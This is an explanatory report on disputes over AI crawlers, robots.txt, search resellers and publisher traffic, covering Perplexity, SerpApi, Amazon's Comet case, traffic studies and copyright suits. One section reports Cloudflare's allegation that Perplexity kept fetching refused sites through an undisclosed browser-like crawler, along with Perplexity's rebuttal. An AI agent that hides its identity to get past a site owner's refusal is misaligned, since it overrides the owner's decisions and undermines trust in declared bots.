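The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google on 9 December 2025, after independent publishers complained about AI Overviews in June 2025. The Commission is examining whether Google broke EU competition rules by using publishers' content for AI without paying them appropriately or giving them a workable way to refuse. The investigation was still open in June 2026, according to PPC Land. The worldwide release of the Search Console setting addresses part of the complaint about refusal, but not the one about payment.

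In the United States, Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in federal court in Washington in September 2025. It alleged that Google was using its power in search to make publishers supply content for AI Overviews, because refusing would mean losing search traffic they could not do without. Publishers can now refuse through the Search Console setting, which did not exist at the time, but the setting does not compensate them for any visits they had already lost.

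## Perplexity, SerpApi and disputed fetching

Perplexity runs an AI answer engine that competes with Google. It publishes two crawler names, PerplexityBot for its search index and Perplexity-User for fetching pages in response to a person's question. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of continuing to fetch pages from sites that had blocked both crawlers, without identifying itself by either name.

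Similar complaints were already a year old. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) describes how lawyers for *Forbes* accused Perplexity of wilful copyright infringement, and how Amazon's hosting business looked into whether Perplexity, a customer, respected robots.txt. Cloudflare also ran an experiment.

### The test with new domains

Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages after they had barred it in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both of its crawler names. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes how Corral, Singhal and colleagues checked this. They bought several new domain names and put pages on them. No search engine had indexed these sites, and nothing public pointed to them. Each site's robots.txt barred all bots, and its firewall blocked both Perplexity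 crawlers by name.

The team then asked Perplexity about the domains and got detailed answers about their content. After the firewall blocked the declared crawler, the team saw requests that looked like they came from an ordinary Chrome browser, sent from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. When the team blocked these requests too, Perplexity gave vaguer answers based on other websites.

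Because the domains were new, Perplexity could hardly have taken the text from training data, an old index or another site's copy, so something must have fetched the pages during the test. But the questions named the domains, which gave Perplexity the addresses. The test is therefore good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages for a user after the site had refused access, but it doesn't show that Perplexity was building an index or a training dataset from them.

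Cloudflare also estimated that Perplexity's undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity-User. Its estimate for the undeclared crawler depends on a "fingerprint" that it derived from network signals and machine learning, and outsiders cannot check that fingerprint. Cloudflare also sells bot blocking, so it gains when site owners worry about crawlers that ignore robots.txt.

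For comparison, the team ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when the file barred it. When the team replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other program made a follow-up request. OpenAI has since changed its policy on ChatGPT-User and robots.txt, so ChatGPT-User may no longer stop when the file bars it.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared crawler to a blocking rule available to all its customers, including those on free plans.

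### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had counted someone else's traffic. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also suggested that Cloudflare had wanted publicity.

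If Perplexity's figure is right, it was responsible for at most 1.5 percent of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it (45,000 out of 3 million requests), and Cloudflare's estimate was far too high. The figure would not explain the test results, because a page that BrowserBase fetches on Perplexity's instructions still ends up in Perplexity's answer, and the 45,000 requests could easily have included the test domains.

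Perplexity's second argument was that a traditional crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them, while its assistant fetches a page when a person wants to know something. On this view, robots.txt doesn't apply to the assistant, just as it doesn't apply to a person using a browser. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* points out that this reframes Cloudflare's main claim without disputing it. Roger Montti, a search consultant who writes for Search Engine Journal, thought Perplexity had made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic.

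Others share Perplexity's view of robots.txt. According to Fox, most user-triggered fetchers ignore the file. Even Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* uses similar language about agents in general, describing the new kind of program as "truly a user's agent".

### How far the browser comparison goes

Suppose a resident of Ostermere asks Perplexity to open the Gazette's flood article and explain it. The resident chose the page and wants to read it now. A browser would also request the page automatically, and many browsers alter what they receive by blocking advertisements or reading the text aloud. The comparison between Perplexity and a browser is fairly convincing in this case.

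It is weaker if the resident only asks how many homes flooded. The service then chooses the pages, and it may consult far more than a person would. Chen and Koudas found an average of 26 pages per question, so a thousand residents asking the same thing could lead to 26,000 page requests, most for pages that no resident ever sees.

Another difference is that a browser keeps its copy on the reader's own device, whereas an answer service receives the text on its servers. This difference is small if the service deletes the text after one answer. But if it keeps the text and uses it for the next person's question, it has started to build an index and can no longer use Perplexity's own distinction between crawling and fetching as a defense. TollBit's tests suggested that some AI services kept pages for a time, but did not establish what Perplexity does.

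Answers from assistants can also reduce the Gazette's advertising income. If 1,000 people open the article in a browser and each sees three advertisements, the Gazette can charge for 3,000 views. If 1,000 people get the answer from an assistant and 50 of them follow the link, it can charge for 150. Ad blockers cost the Gazette money in the same way, so lost advertising doesn't by itself prove that a fetch is unlike a browser visit. But a person with an ad blocker still visits the Gazette's site, where the editors can ask for a subscription, while a person using an assistant may read only the answer a model produced from the page.

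None of this addresses Cloudflare's complaint about identity. A site can refuse browsers as well as crawlers. Even if a fetch for a user deserves the same treatment as a visit, that is only a reason for the site's owner to allow Perplexity-User, and the owner can still refuse. It does not justify returning to the site without using that name after the owner has refused.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

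The comparison reached a federal appeals court in a case about an actual browser, Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025. Comet works much like Chrome but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can carry out tasks such as shopping. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

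Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Much of the dispute concerned Comet's User-Agent text, which did not show when the Assistant was active. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still let Comet's human users shop.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 a district judge in California sided with Amazon, after indicating that the case was a close call, and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. The order never took full effect, because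 the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal.

At the hearing in June, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of entering Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click. It relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a service that combined people's social media accounts and kept causing messages to be sent inside Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. One of the judges, Eric Tung, said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," as quoted on Stockopedia, and suggested that users might be handing Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers.

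On 4 August 2026 the court ruled for Perplexity and lifted the order. It held that the person using Comet accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court did not read that word to include software. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but they never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court found the Power Ventures decision of limited help because the judges in that case had assumed, without discussion, that the company had accessed Facebook. It also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts should resolve real doubts in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

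WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on how such laws apply to AI agents. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that earlier scraping cases were mostly about whether a company was authorised to enter a site, while this one was about whether the company had entered at all.

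The ruling depended on how Comet is built, so it helps Perplexity less with its other products. Comet sends requests from the user's computer, but Perplexity-User sends them from Perplexity's machines, so Perplexity can't argue that it never contacts the website. Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable on different facts or under other kinds of law, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms of service.

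The Gazette could find Comet harder to notice than any crawler. If a subscriber logs in and asks the Assistant to summarise an article, the text reaches Perplexity's servers in a screenshot, but the Gazette's log will show the subscriber's own IP address and what looks like a normal browser.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then returned to the district court, where the case continues. Its amended complaint relied on contract law instead of hacking law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

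In the same week, Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse. It showed customers a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent had breached the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta said the assistant cannot see people's passwords.

Contract law is useful to Amazon because its customers accept its conditions when they open an account. A newspaper could make the same argument about its subscribers, but it would have more difficulty with free articles, because their readers may never have agreed to any conditions.

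### Search results for sale

An AI company can also get a site's text without sending the site a request. SerpApi, a Texas company, sells copies of search results. ("SERP" is short for search engine results page.) When a customer sends a query such as "Ostermere flood", SerpApi runs it on Google and returns the titles, links and extracts as structured data. Businesses have long used such services to track their search rankings. An AI company can put the extracts directly into a model's context window.

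The flood article would take this route:

| Step | What happens | What the Gazette's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Googlebot copies the article | One request from Googlebot |
| 2 | Google shows its headline and an extract in search results | Nothing |
| 3 | A reseller copies the results page | Nothing |
| 4 | An AI company buys the copy and gives the text to a model | Nothing |
| 5 | A person reads the model's answer | Nothing, unless the person clicks a link |

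Even if the Gazette blocked every AI crawler in robots.txt and at its firewall, this route would be unaffected. The reseller gets only what Google displays, normally an extract rather than the whole article, but that may be enough to answer a simple question.

The editors' only technical controls are those that limit what Google shows, such as nosnippet and noindex. These also limit what ordinary searchers see, so the Gazette would have to give up some search traffic to keep its text from a company it has never dealt with.

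### Reddit's planted post

Reddit, the discussion site, licenses its content to AI developers, including Google and OpenAI. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in federal court in New York. It said that the data companies had taken Reddit posts from Google's search results on a huge scale and that Perplexity was a customer of at least one of them.

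Reddit's best evidence came from a trap, a test post that it compared to a marked banknote. According to the complaint, only Google's search engine could crawl the post, and it was not available anywhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answer engine could reproduce its contents.

Reddit's trap resembles Cloudflare's test but suggests that Perplexity got the text by a different route. Cloudflare's text was on a site that nobody had indexed, which suggests that Perplexity fetched it directly. Reddit's text was in Google's index and, if Reddit set up the post correctly, nowhere else, which suggests that Perplexity got it through Google's results. The post does not show whether SerpApi or another company copied those results. Reddit would need the defendants' records to show that.

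Reddit's main claim is under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. An ordinary copyright claim concerns the copying itself. Section 1201 makes sense for Reddit because its users generally keep the copyright in their posts and give the site only a licence. But the measure at issue belonged to Google and controlled access to Google's results, so Reddit has to persuade the court that it can sue over the bypassing of another company's measure.

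Perplexity replied that it summarises Reddit discussions and links to them but does not train models on Reddit's content, so a training licence would make no sense. Oxylabs argued that no company should claim ownership of public data that does not belong to it. SerpApi said it strongly disagreed with the allegations and would defend itself. Perplexity's argument relies on the distinction between retrieval and training. That distinction may describe its product correctly, but it has little to do with section 1201, which concerns how someone got to the text rather than what they did with it afterwards.

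### Google's suit against SerpApi

Google brought its own case in federal court in California in December 2025, also under section 1201. It said that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of artificial searches a day and gets around SearchGuard, a system Google introduced in January 2025 to keep automated programs out of its results. It also emphasised that its results contain material it licenses from others, such as photographs, and that SerpApi resells this material.

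SerpApi says it provides the same information that anyone can see in a browser without logging in. It has asked the court to dismiss Google's suit, arguing that Google does not own the copyright in most of what its search results display and is using copyright law to protect its business. Neither Google's suit nor Reddit's has gone to trial.

Google's position is ironic, since it built its index by copying other people's pages without asking. Google responds that it follows robots.txt and lets sites withdraw, while SerpApi takes the text regardless of what a site has chosen. The difference is real, because the Gazette can use a noindex rule to keep a page out of Google's results but publishes no instructions addressed to SerpApi.

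Publishers might still have mixed feelings about a victory for Google. It would make their settings with Google more reliable, because others would get fewer copies of their content through the results page. But it would also strengthen Google's control over who can use the largest index of the web, which smaller AI companies cannot easily rebuild. Perplexity faces separate copyright claims from publishers including Dow Jones, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*.

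### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

A few well-publicised disputes are weak evidence of how crawlers behave in general. In a controlled study published in 2025, *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim and colleagues used their university's web logs to follow 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while changing the robots.txt files on their own servers. Some versions set only minor limits, such as a pause between requests, and the strictest barred bots from the whole site.

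Compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter, as Mehri and colleagues also note in their summary of the study. Some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt. This is discouraging for publishers, because a bot may obey a request to slow down, which matters least to them, but ignore a ban.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues, who found that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. This is compatible with poor average compliance across a sample of 130 bots, because that sample includes many obscure ones. The Gazette's editors can reasonably expect GPTBot to obey their file, but it would be unwise to assume that an unfamiliar crawler will.

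Programs that use another bot's name complicate all such studies. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that these impostors account for some of the disobedience Kim's team recorded. Suppose a log contains 1,000 requests under the name GPTBot. The real GPTBot made 900 of them, all for permitted pages, and impostors made the other 100, all for barred pages. Someone who trusts the names would conclude that GPTBot complies 90 percent of the time, when the true figure is 100 percent.

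Studies of self-declared bots can also undercount a company's violations. A company that obeys robots.txt under its own name but ignores it under a false one will look fully compliant in such a study. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing roughly this. Checking IP addresses removes impostors from the count but does not find the requests that the company sent under a false name.

Researchers can also add to the problem. When Steinacker-Olsztyn's team tested whether news sites blocked crawlers, it sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, so the sites' logs recorded ClaudeBot visits that did not come from Anthropic. The team found that the blocking it measured depended only on the name in the request. Such a block stops both the real crawler and others using its name, but lets through a crawler that uses a name the site doesn't block.

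### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would replace the typed name with a digital signature that is hard to fake. The bot's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other in a directory on its own website. The bot signs each request with the private key, and the site receiving the request uses the public key to check the signature. Corral and colleagues reported in 2025 that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's program for carrying out tasks on the web, was already signing its requests.

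A toy version of RSA, an older signature method, shows why this works. Let the message be the number 5, the private key 7, and the public key the pair 3 and 33. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33:

```
The bot signs:        5^7 mod 33 = 14
The website checks:  14^3 mod 33 = 5
```

The check gives back the original message, 5, so the website accepts the request. If an impostor attaches the signature 14 to a different message, such as 6, the check still gives 5 and the website rejects the request. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys are far too long for that. Web Bot Auth generally uses a newer method than RSA, with the same division between private and public keys. The signed message includes the website's host name and an expiry time, so an impostor cannot reuse a signature on another site or after it expires.

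If OpenAI signed every GPTBot request, the Gazette could refuse any unsigned request under that name, including the 100 impostors in the example. Signatures don't help against a program that doesn't sign its requests and claims to be an ordinary browser. A site would still have to detect it by its behaviour, as Cloudflare tried to do with Perplexity.

A valid signature also doesn't show why a page was requested. Cloudflare runs a signed service called Browser Run, which loads web pages for customers who want to take screenshots, make PDFs, extract content or let AI agents browse. Cloudflare labels the access "intermediary", meaning that people other than the operator can control what the bot does. If Browser Run requested the flood article, the signature would show the Gazette that the request came from Cloudflare's service, but not whether the customer was a resident saving a PDF for an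 insurance claim or a company collecting local news to train a model.

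## What crawling costs websites and sends back

A website pays to answer every request, including those that will never bring it a visitor. Most published figures combine at least two of search crawling, retrieval for AI answers and training-data collection, so the cost and return of each are hard to work out separately.

### Why rarely read pages cost more

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has a media library called Wikimedia Commons that holds 144 million images, videos and other files, according to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). The bandwidth used to download multimedia files rose by 50 percent between January 2024 and April 2025. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes the rise to programs collecting training material, not to human readers.

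Bots account for about 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). By this rough measure, a bot's page view causes about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. The figures cover all bots, so they don't show how much of the cost comes from collecting training data.

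The difference arises because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in caches. People mostly read those pages, so a cache can often serve their requests. Crawlers request any address they find, and Wikimedia explains in a set of slides that crawler requests are more likely to reach its main data centre.

Suppose the Ostermere Gazette's cache keeps every page that someone has opened in the past day. If 1,000 people read the flood article, the server builds the page once and the cache supplies the other 999 copies. If a crawler requests 1,000 old articles that nobody has opened for months, the server has to build all 1,000 pages. The crawler sent the same number of requests as the readers, but the server had to build 1,000 times as many pages.

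Caches also work less well during major news events, when editors keep changing a page and each change makes the cached copy out of date. Wikimedia gives the example of 8 May 2025, when the announcement of Pope Leo XIV sent a surge of readers to Wikipedia. A data centre already busy with crawlers has less capacity for such a surge.

Small sites have less capacity to handle crawlers. In January 2025 OpenAI's crawlers visited Triplegangers, which sells 3D models, so often that its online shop went down, according to the newsletter article *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*. Techdirt reports that many open-source software projects have struggled under similar traffic.

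Newer evidence is about wasted requests rather than costs. In October 2026, 38.9 percent of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network received an error code in the 400s, up from 33.1 percent in January, according to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026). These errors include deliberate refusals as well as requests for missing pages, so the figure doesn't measure waste directly. The same month, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it was working with OpenAI to help AI services keep up with changes to websites with fewer wasted requests. With information about which of the Gazette's pages had changed, a crawler could fetch the corrected flood article and skip the unchanged pages.

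### Pages crawled for each visit

Cloudflare's crawl-to-refer ratio is the number of pages a company's crawlers request divided by the number of visits its services refer to websites. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* counts only HTML pages in both counts, so image downloads do not affect the ratio.

Suppose that in one month OpenAI's programs request 12,000 of the Gazette's pages, 9,000 of them through GPTBot. ChatGPT sends 100 visitors, but only 20 of their browsers name ChatGPT as the referring site. The ratio then depends on what is counted:

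| What is counted | Pages | Visits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, and visits that name ChatGPT | 12,000 | 20 | 600:1 |
| All requests and all visits | 12,000 | 100 | 120:1 |
| Only requests for search and answers, and all visits | 3,000 | 100 | 30:1 |

Cloudflare's method gives the first figure. The third would be more useful to an editor deciding whether to allow OAI-SearchBot.

SEOmator, which makes a search-optimisation tool, collected Cloudflare's actual ratios for 2026. The October figures cover the first 30 days of the month.

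| Pages crawled per visit | January | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 340 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 548 | 484 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 2,372 | 4,049 |

Perplexity's ratio rose mainly because the company crawled more. PerplexityBot's share of AI bots' requests increased from 0.18 percent in June to 2.57 percent in October, and visits from Perplexity did not increase as fast.

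OpenAI's October figure is misleading. In the week beginning 13 September, 149 of the 274 visits that ChatGPT sent to SEOmator's website had referrer information identifying ChatGPT. In the week beginning 18 October, only three of 601 did. SEOmator could still recognise the others by a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, but Cloudflare's ratio doesn't count visits that way. Over the same weeks, Cloudflare's weekly ratio for OpenAI rose from 361 to 1,995. SEOmator's data cover only one site, but the timing suggests that much of the increase came from missing referrer information. Chowdhury notes that visits from mobile and desktop apps often lack this information too.

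The ratio also compares training crawls with visits from search and AI answers. Training accounted for about 44 percent of AI bots' requests in October, and those requests do not produce visits. Comparisons with Google are particularly difficult because Googlebot's copies can serve both search and training, so Google needs no separate training crawl that would raise its ratio. Most of the visits in Google's figure probably come from ordinary search results, so 3.8 pages per visit is a poor measure of how many people click through from its AI answers.

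SEOmator attributes the fall in Anthropic's ratio to Claude sending more visitors, while Chowdhury links part of an earlier fall to Anthropic's decision to divide its crawling between separate bots. Both visits and crawling seem to have changed. Claude's share of all referrals rose from 0.30 percent in August to 0.40 percent in October. If total referrals and Anthropic's crawling had stayed the same, this increase alone would have lowered the ratio from 909 to about 680, but the ratio fell to 484. ClaudeBot's share of all crawler traffic also fell, from 19.5 percent in July to 11.8 percent in October.

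Even for the same company, published crawl-to-referral ratios vary widely. *Everyone Is Quoting the Same Number and Getting Different Answers* (Forrester, 2026) lists seven ratios for Anthropic published within about 13 months, from 70,900 down to 2,237, all attributed to Cloudflare. Two of them supposedly describe the same month. Ratios change with the dates and industries selected, and Google's rose from about 3 to 30 and fell back in the first seven months of 2025, according to Search Engine Land. Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so it also benefits when the imbalance looks large.

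Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that human traffic fell by as much as 40 percent in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. That figure is the largest fall, not the typical one, and it doesn't show that crawling caused the decline.

### Do AI Overviews reduce clicks?

The crawl-to-refer ratio cannot show how many visits a site would have received without AI answers. Researchers have tried to estimate this for Google's AI Overviews.

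*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The researchers recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, then repeated their Google searches in April to see which produced an AI Overview. About 18 percent of the searches did.

| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
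|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

This doesn't prove that the overviews caused the difference, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Google shows overviews more often for questions, and someone who asks "When was Mill Street bridge built?" may need only a date, which an ordinary extract could also provide. The difference did remain after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the search and for each person's general habits. Some people may also have seen a different page in March from the one the researchers loaded in April.

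*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it reports a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a Chrome extension for the study. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid AI Overviews from 374 and moved the other results up, and sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. Many people in the AI Mode group left the study or got around the extension, so the results for that group are only exploratory.

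The two main groups made 70,132 searches over two weeks. Google produced an overview, or would have produced one, for about 42 percent of them. For those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. With the overview, 72 percent of searches led to no such click, compared with 54 percent without it. In a revised version of the paper, the reduction in clicks is 39.8 percent, according to Agarwal (2026).

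For searches that produced no overview, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if the extension had no other effect. The reduction appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page, where Google put it in more than 80 percent of cases. If 42 percent of searches have an overview and the others are unaffected, the average reduction in clicks across all searches is about 15 percent.

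The experiment included only people who take part in paid online studies, using desktop computers. It measured clicks to the web as a whole, not to newspapers. It did not test what happens to a site that opts out while others continue to supply the answers.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the effect on one large site, Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until after 2024. The researchers used this gap to compare traffic to about 500,000 English articles with traffic to their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, before and after the US change. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the German and French articles to estimate what would have happened to the English ones without AI Overviews.

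Monthly visits from search engines to the average English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 84.3 percent of the earlier level. For the average German article, they fell from 624 to 557, or 89.2 percent. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so English articles got about 5.5 percent fewer search visits than they would have if their traffic had followed the German trend. The same comparison with French gives 4.8 percent. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) repeats an older estimate of about 15 percent, which is out of date.

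The loss is smaller than in the experiment partly because it is an average that includes many searches without an overview. Also, only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's visitors are in the United States. If they accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by nearly 14 percent. The method can't rule out other changes that affected English readers more than German and French ones, such as a faster move to ChatGPT.

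Wikipedia's experience may not apply to every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that comments on Reddit increased after its communities were exposed to AI Overviews. Google's overviews cite Reddit often, including for searches where it would not normally rank highly, so Reddit may gain readers who would not otherwise have found it.

### Google's objections

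Google called the Pew study's methodology flawed, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). Google has also criticised other studies for using the wrong periods and unrepresentative searches, PPC Land reports. It argues that AI Overviews make searching easier, which could lead people to search more, and that those who do click are more valuable visitors.

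Some of these objections are fair. Michigan Public reports that a travel blog, The Planet D, closed after its traffic fell 90 percent following the introduction of AI Overviews. Google also updated its main ranking system in August 2024, so the timing alone can't show how much of such a loss came from the overviews.

The objections are much less persuasive against Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which compared randomly assigned groups over the same weeks and used searches that people chose themselves. Hiding the overviews did not change how often people searched, so the overviews did not appear to prompt extra searches that would make up for the lost clicks. They also found no difference in how long visitors stayed on a site or how often they left quickly, which contradicts Google's claim that the overviews send more valuable visitors. Users rated their search experience about equally with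 and without the overviews.

The experiment did not include phone users, so Google could still argue that they behave differently. Google has the data to test this on a far larger group.

### Publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that traffic to large news publishers fell after they blocked AI crawlers. They studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC, and used old copies of robots.txt to find when each site first blocked any AI crawler. Twenty-four of the sites eventually did so, mostly from mid-2023 onwards. Using a form of difference-in-differences, the researchers compared each blocker's traffic with that of sites that had not blocked AI crawlers by then. They ended the analysis at May 2024 so that AI Overviews would not affect the results.

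The estimated changes within six weeks of blocking, converted here from logarithms to percentages, were similar in three sets of data:

| Source of traffic data | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, total visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, estimated visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, browsing by US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore figures matter most for advertising and subscriptions because they count people, not bots. They are consistent with either a substantial loss of readers or no loss. Another method applied to the same data gave a fall of only about 2 percent. An earlier version of the paper reported falls of 23 percent in total traffic and 14 percent in human traffic, which still appear in articles such as one by PPC Land.

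The effect was also limited to the largest sites. Among the 500 biggest news sites, Semrush's data showed a fall of about 7 percent for the top 50, a smaller and statistically uncertain fall for the next 50, and no fall for the rest. A local newspaper like the Gazette therefore has little reason to expect a loss based on this study. Even for the large sites, the estimates were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

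Zhao and Berman tested several other explanations. The blockers' traffic had not been falling relative to that of other sites beforehand, and a recent fall did not make a site more likely to block. When they assigned false blocking dates at random, they found no similar pattern. Of the 24 blockers, 19 made no other changes to robots.txt around that time, and the other five did not change their rules for the main search crawlers.

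These checks don't cover everything a publisher might have changed. A site could have tightened its paywall or spent less on promotion in the same month without altering robots.txt. Also, only six sites never blocked, so the comparison relied heavily on sites that would soon block too.

The researchers suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers that blocked AI crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting their sites. But a new rule against GPTBot can affect only future models, and six weeks is a short time for a new model to appear. Blocking retrieval could reduce mentions sooner, but AI services sent publishers little traffic before May 2024. The study counts a rule against any AI crawler as blocking, so it can't separate the effect of blocking training from that of blocking retrieval.

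A replication using data from 2025 or 2026 would be valuable, particularly if it separated sites that block only training crawlers from those that also block AI search crawlers. *When Search Eats the Web* bases its economic model on the finding but does not retest it. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. Others may accept a temporary loss in the hope of a better licensing deal.

### Archives and researchers

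Blocking can also affect crawlers unrelated to AI products. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Chowdhury, warn that publishers reacting to commercial training crawlers also shut out archives and researchers. A site can exempt crawlers by name in robots.txt, but few editors will know the name of a university's crawler.

In Zhao and Berman's data, three News Corp sites, including the *New York Post*, introduced their first rules against AI crawlers and, around the same time, added rules for crawlers that the researchers describe as archival. One of these crawlers was ia_archiver, a name long associated with the Internet Archive.

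Common Crawl's CCBot is a harder case because both AI developers and academic researchers use its archive. On 26 October 2026, 12.5 percent of the 4,367 robots.txt files that Cloudflare examined on leading sites barred CCBot from at least some pages, according to SEOmator. The number of files barring it had risen by 92 in three weeks, but Cloudflare had also examined 110 more files.

Research on AI crawlers depends on archives. Zhao and Berman could date the publishers' decisions only because the HTTP Archive, which records how websites are built, had kept old copies of their robots.txt files. Archives also preserve earlier versions of news reports. If the Gazette blocks archive crawlers, in 2040 a historian studying the flood may find an article reporting 60 houses under water, but no public copy of the earlier version that reported 40.

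## The New York Times v. OpenAI and other copyright cases

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT and other AI products. The lawsuit covers both training and retrieval, so it could show whether American copyright law treats them differently. It is now one of about a dozen cases grouped before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He had not ruled by 11 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

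Four other news organisations are suing alongside the *Times*: the publishers of the New York *Daily News* and seven other newspapers, the online publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept.

### Four factors and four copies

The main defence is fair use, which depends on the same four factors as it did in the older search-engine cases: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a commercial user whose purpose is close to the original's usually needs a particular justification for copying it. Under the second factor, a news report gets less protection than a novel.

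An AI company may copy the Ostermere Gazette's flood article at four points, and each copy raises a different argument:

| Where the copy is | For fair use | Against fair use |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | The model learns patterns of language, and no reader sees the copy | The developer took the whole article and could have paid for a licence |
| Search index | Courts have allowed this when the index sends readers to the page | The index now supplies answers that replace the visit |
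| Context window | The copy is temporary, and the model needs it to give a current answer | The model uses the article for its original purpose, to inform someone about the flood |
| Answer | Facts are free, and the answer links to the source | The answer repeats the article's wording, or so much of it that nobody needs the original |

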